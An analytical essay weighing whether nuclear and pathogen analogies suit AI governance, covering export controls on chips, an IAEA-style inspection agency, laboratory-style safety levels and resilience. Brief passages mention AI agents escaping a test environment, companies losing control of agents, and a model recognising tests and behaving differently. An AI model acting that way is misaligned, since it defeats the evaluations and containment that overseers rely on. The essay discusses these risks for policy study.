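Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two researchers on military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI isn't a weapon. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They accept that AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, but reply that training more physicists does too, and that governments don't regulate advanced degrees like weapons.

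The comparison with physicists isn't very reassuring. Training a physicist takes years, while anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a model. Governments also restrict some of what physicists know. American law, for example, treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even if the person who thought of them never worked for the government.

The fact that AI is general-purpose is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. Chemistry is a general science too, and governments ban nerve agents without banning chemistry. Because AI has so many uses, banning all of it would sacrifice far too many benefits, so any restriction has to target particular abilities or uses.

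Horowitz and Kahn have a better argument about what it means to possess the technology. A country's first nuclear bomb, however crude, changes how others treat that country. AI has no such threshold, because a slightly worse model is usually only slightly less useful. Nuclear nonproliferation tries to stop countries from getting the bomb, but it isn't clear where a similar policy would draw the line for AI. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day create a threshold by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven.

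In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) instead consider whether peaceful use can be separated from harmful use. They argue that it can for nuclear technology, because a power station can run without uranium enriched to bomb grade or plutonium extracted from used fuel. No setting separates a model that helps to design medicines from one that helps to design poisons. They overstate how clear the nuclear distinction is, since France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel and some research reactors have used bomb-grade uranium. But inspectors can at least measure how enriched uranium is, while they have no similar measure of whether someone is using a model for harm.

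Companies also build most AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised discussions in which experts also saw this as a basic difference. It matters for policy because an agreement between two presidents to stop AI development would work only if they could also make dozens of firms obey. Still, private companies also make most of the world's chemicals, and that industry came to accept inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons, so the difference isn't decisive.

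Because models are so hard to contain, Klyman and Piliero would mainly limit what countries do with them. They cite a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to warn each other about serious incidents or the start of very large training runs. They also cite the 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal business secrets by hacking, but by 2018 a senior US official was accusing China of breaking it. Promises about behaviour work only if someone can trace it, and they don't bind criminals.

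*Today’s AI Threat*, a 2024 CISAC article by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They expect AI to disrupt society through a chain of uncertain effects, as disinformation and fake media weaken people's trust in each other and in elections. They warn that treating AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing threat could repeat the thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

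That claim about how AI causes harm fits some kinds of harm better than others. Distrust can build up over years, but the Hugging Face break-in took days. Nuclear winter also has a clear cause, nuclear war, which governments can try to prevent, whereas a slow loss of trust has no single cause.

AI agents that act on their own fit the weapons class worst. Treaties forbid countries to build, keep or use certain weapons, and are based on the assumption that every attack is deliberate. A company could lose control of an agent that it owned legally and never meant to use against anyone. Loss of control is one of the main reasons for thinking that AI could be as serious a threat as nuclear war, but policies designed for weapons help least with it.

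### Limiting access or preparing for misuse

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose treating AI like a weapon. They would put much less effort into nonproliferation (limiting who has powerful models) and much more into resilience (society's ability to withstand misuse and recover from it). They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce as training gets cheaper and the knowledge spreads. They also think it would leave the world relying on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could affect almost everyone.

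They also doubt that a model can detect misuse, because it often lacks the context. A request for a persuasive email to a company's customers looks much the same whether it comes from the company or from a fraudster. An email provider can check the sender's address and the links in the message, so it is better placed to stop the fraud.

This argument is convincing for fraud and many kinds of hacking, because such attacks happen all the time, each does limited damage, and defenders learn from them. It is less convincing for a contagious pathogen, because one failure could start a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about attackers' advantage is strongest here. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, while even the COVID-19 vaccine took almost a year. If a new closed model made it much easier to create pathogens, an open-weight equivalent could be free to download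 before anyone had a vaccine against the first of those pathogens.

Limits on access can also give people time to become more resilient. Horowitz and Kahn, who oppose nuclear-style controls, accept that export controls can delay competitors and say the question is then how to use the time. A government could spend it stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and repairing old software. But limits on open-weight models also reduce resilience, because a hospital or small utility without access to a good model can't use one to find flaws in its own software.

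The two sides disagree less about biology than one would expect from their labels. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which is one way to stop misuse after someone has consulted a model. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to adopt similar checks. Screening DNA orders limits who can obtain something dangerous, so part of the dispute is about whether to restrict the model or the materials.

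Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave plenty of time to adapt. Models have improved very quickly since they wrote, but hospitals and power companies still change slowly. This slowness supports their prediction that institutions will adopt AI gradually, but it also makes it riskier to rely on those institutions to adapt their defences in time.

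### Are pathogens a better comparison?

AI and contagious pathogens can both copy themselves, at least in principle, and both are easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* nevertheless argues that the differences matter more, starting with what each can attack. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences, and have been studied extensively. AI could also harm people through their bodies, but it could do so through computers, power grids, courts, governments and the economy as well, most of which were not built to withstand such an attack.

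Manheim adds that societies are much better organised against disease than against AI risks. Doctors know which illnesses they must report and to whom, whereas AI companies had no comparable rules. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

Readers of the post objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would not say the immune system is well understood. Manheim replied that scientists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to test a vaccine, but that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

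How much the difference in targets matters depends on the attack. Masks and vaccines work against a virus made with AI as they would against any other virus, because the target is still the human body, but they are useless if an AI agent attacks a power grid. COVID-19 also showed that a target as well studied as the human body can still be vulnerable.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought Manheim was asking the wrong question. He compared it to asking whether he and Manheim are more alike than different. They are very alike in anatomy but probably not in taste in films, so the question has no answer unless it specifies what to compare. Similarly, a difference between AI and pathogens can undermine a particular point, but it can't make the whole comparison good or bad.

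Manheim suggested that adding "often" to the title might answer this objection, and Byrnes thought that would be an improvement. But Manheim maintained that people make the comparison carelessly, for example by saying governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. Manheim accepted narrower uses, such as pointing to COVID-19 to explain why it is important to act early against something that grows exponentially. By the end, they mostly disagreed about how carefully people make the comparison.

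Byrnes is right about the logic, and the same test works for nuclear comparisons. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with a president who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons to show the danger of leaving so much to one person. That danger doesn't depend on whether an AI model resembles a missile. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds several uses of the analogy of this kind.

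In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. A work in Hatz's review concludes that countries behind in AI will likewise reject any agreement that seems to keep them there. This lesson from the plan's failure carries over well to AI because it depends on how rivals behave rather than how bombs work. FIIA's briefing paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* similarly warns, based on the nuclear arms race, that unrestrained competition would speed the spread of unsafe AI.

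People also use the comparison with weapons to borrow ideas, which can mislead if they borrow the names too. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the original doctrine, each side expected the other to retaliate after an attack. In the AI version, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. That is more like Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor than Cold War deterrence. It relies on rivals being able to find and damage the project, which is much easier if the project needs an enormous data centre than if it fits in a few shipping containers.

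### Testing three borrowed policies

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) rated AI as less suited to international agreement than past weapons on most of eight dimensions. These ratings are one person's judgement, and a general rating can't show which policies would work. It is more useful to follow Byrnes and ask what each policy relies on.

| Policy | Borrowed from | What it relies on | Does AI have it? |
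|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Nuclear weapons | A scarce input that others can't copy or replace | Partly. Advanced chips are scarce, but finished models are easy to copy |
| Inspection agency | Nuclear technology | Physical evidence, and states that will let inspectors in | Partly. Inspectors could count chips, but couldn't easily tell what a model is for |
| Laboratory-style safety levels | Pathogens | A known danger that barriers can keep inside | To some extent before release, and not once the weights are public |

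#### Export controls

Countries that export nuclear materials can block a buyer by refusing to sell, because there are few other sources. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system as a kind of cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Advanced chips come close to meeting that condition for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop replacements.

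Even controls that make chips much more expensive may not cause a long delay. If they multiply the cost of computation by m, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed sixfold each year, the delay in reaching a given level of capability is

delay in years = ln(m) / ln(6)

Tripling the cost would delay a group by about seven months, and multiplying it by ten would delay it by about 15. The sixfold figure is uncertain, and a group that can't buy enough chips at any price would have to wait longer. Several months could still be valuable if defenders used them well.

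Chip controls can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, favour controls on computing hardware but acknowledge that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent of publishing a model's weights.

Export controls don't suit biological weapons very well either, although these have been classed as WMD since 1948. In 2003 the United States started an initiative to intercept shipments of WMD materials. Enemark thinks it can do little about pathogens, because people move them in tiny quantities and scientists may soon be able to build whole microorganisms from scratch. An AI model is even easier to move than a pathogen, so controls on its spread have the same weakness.

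#### An inspection agency

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and OpenAI's Sam Altman both suggested an international agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Afina and Lewis reply that IAEA inspections work because bombs need special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is software. This is true of a finished model, but the data centre that trained it is physical, and an agency could count its chips. The agency would still have to tell military AI from civilian AI, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe identify.

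A bigger difference is which countries would have to accept inspectors. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and those states let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency that exempted the leading countries in the same way would miss most of the danger, because the largest models come from the United States and China. An effective agency would have to inspect the most powerful countries from the start, so the American and Soviet missile inspections are a closer precedent than the IAEA.

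In return for inspections, countries without nuclear weapons also got help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours weren't building bombs. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in Hatz's review, would offer countries a share of AI's benefits in a similar exchange. This might persuade countries that lack advanced AI, but it offers little to the two that already have it. To accept inspections, those two would need to fear each other's AI projects, or an accident in their own, more than they feared being inspected.

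*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* warns that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads as software. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, even though the bombing had convinced almost everyone of the danger. There is no such agreement about the danger of AI. Governments could start with something smaller, such as a pact between a few countries to declare their largest data centres.

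#### Laboratory-style safety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic copied the idea in 2023, when it introduced AI Safety Levels that require stronger security and safeguards as models become more capable. Klyman and Piliero want governments to go further and make companies assess advanced models in secure facilities before release, as scientists do for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. They would also have one agency approve the work and give a separate agency the power to shut it down.

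Biosafety levels rely on knowing roughly how dangerous an organism is before anyone handles it. Scientists have decades of records on anthrax and Ebola. Developers can find out what a new AI model can do only by testing it, and tests can miss things. If a model has five dangerous abilities and the tests have an 80% chance of finding each, they will miss at least one about two-thirds of the time. Later training can also give a model new abilities, much as a virus can mutate. Unlike a virus, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

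A high-security laboratory tries never to let a pathogen out, while an AI company makes its money by giving millions of people access to its model. Safety levels for AI therefore have to cover what users may do with the model as well as how the company guards the weights. They make the most sense before release, when the company can still limit who uses the model and what it connects to. Even then, the Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can get out of a test environment. Once a company publishes the weights, it no longer decides what precautions people take.

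Manheim points out that laboratory staff also have a personal reason to follow the rules, because they could be the first to catch the disease. An engineer who skips a safety test on a model is in no more danger than anyone else and may finish the project sooner. Companies that adopt safety levels would therefore have a greater need than laboratories for someone outside the project to check that staff follow them.
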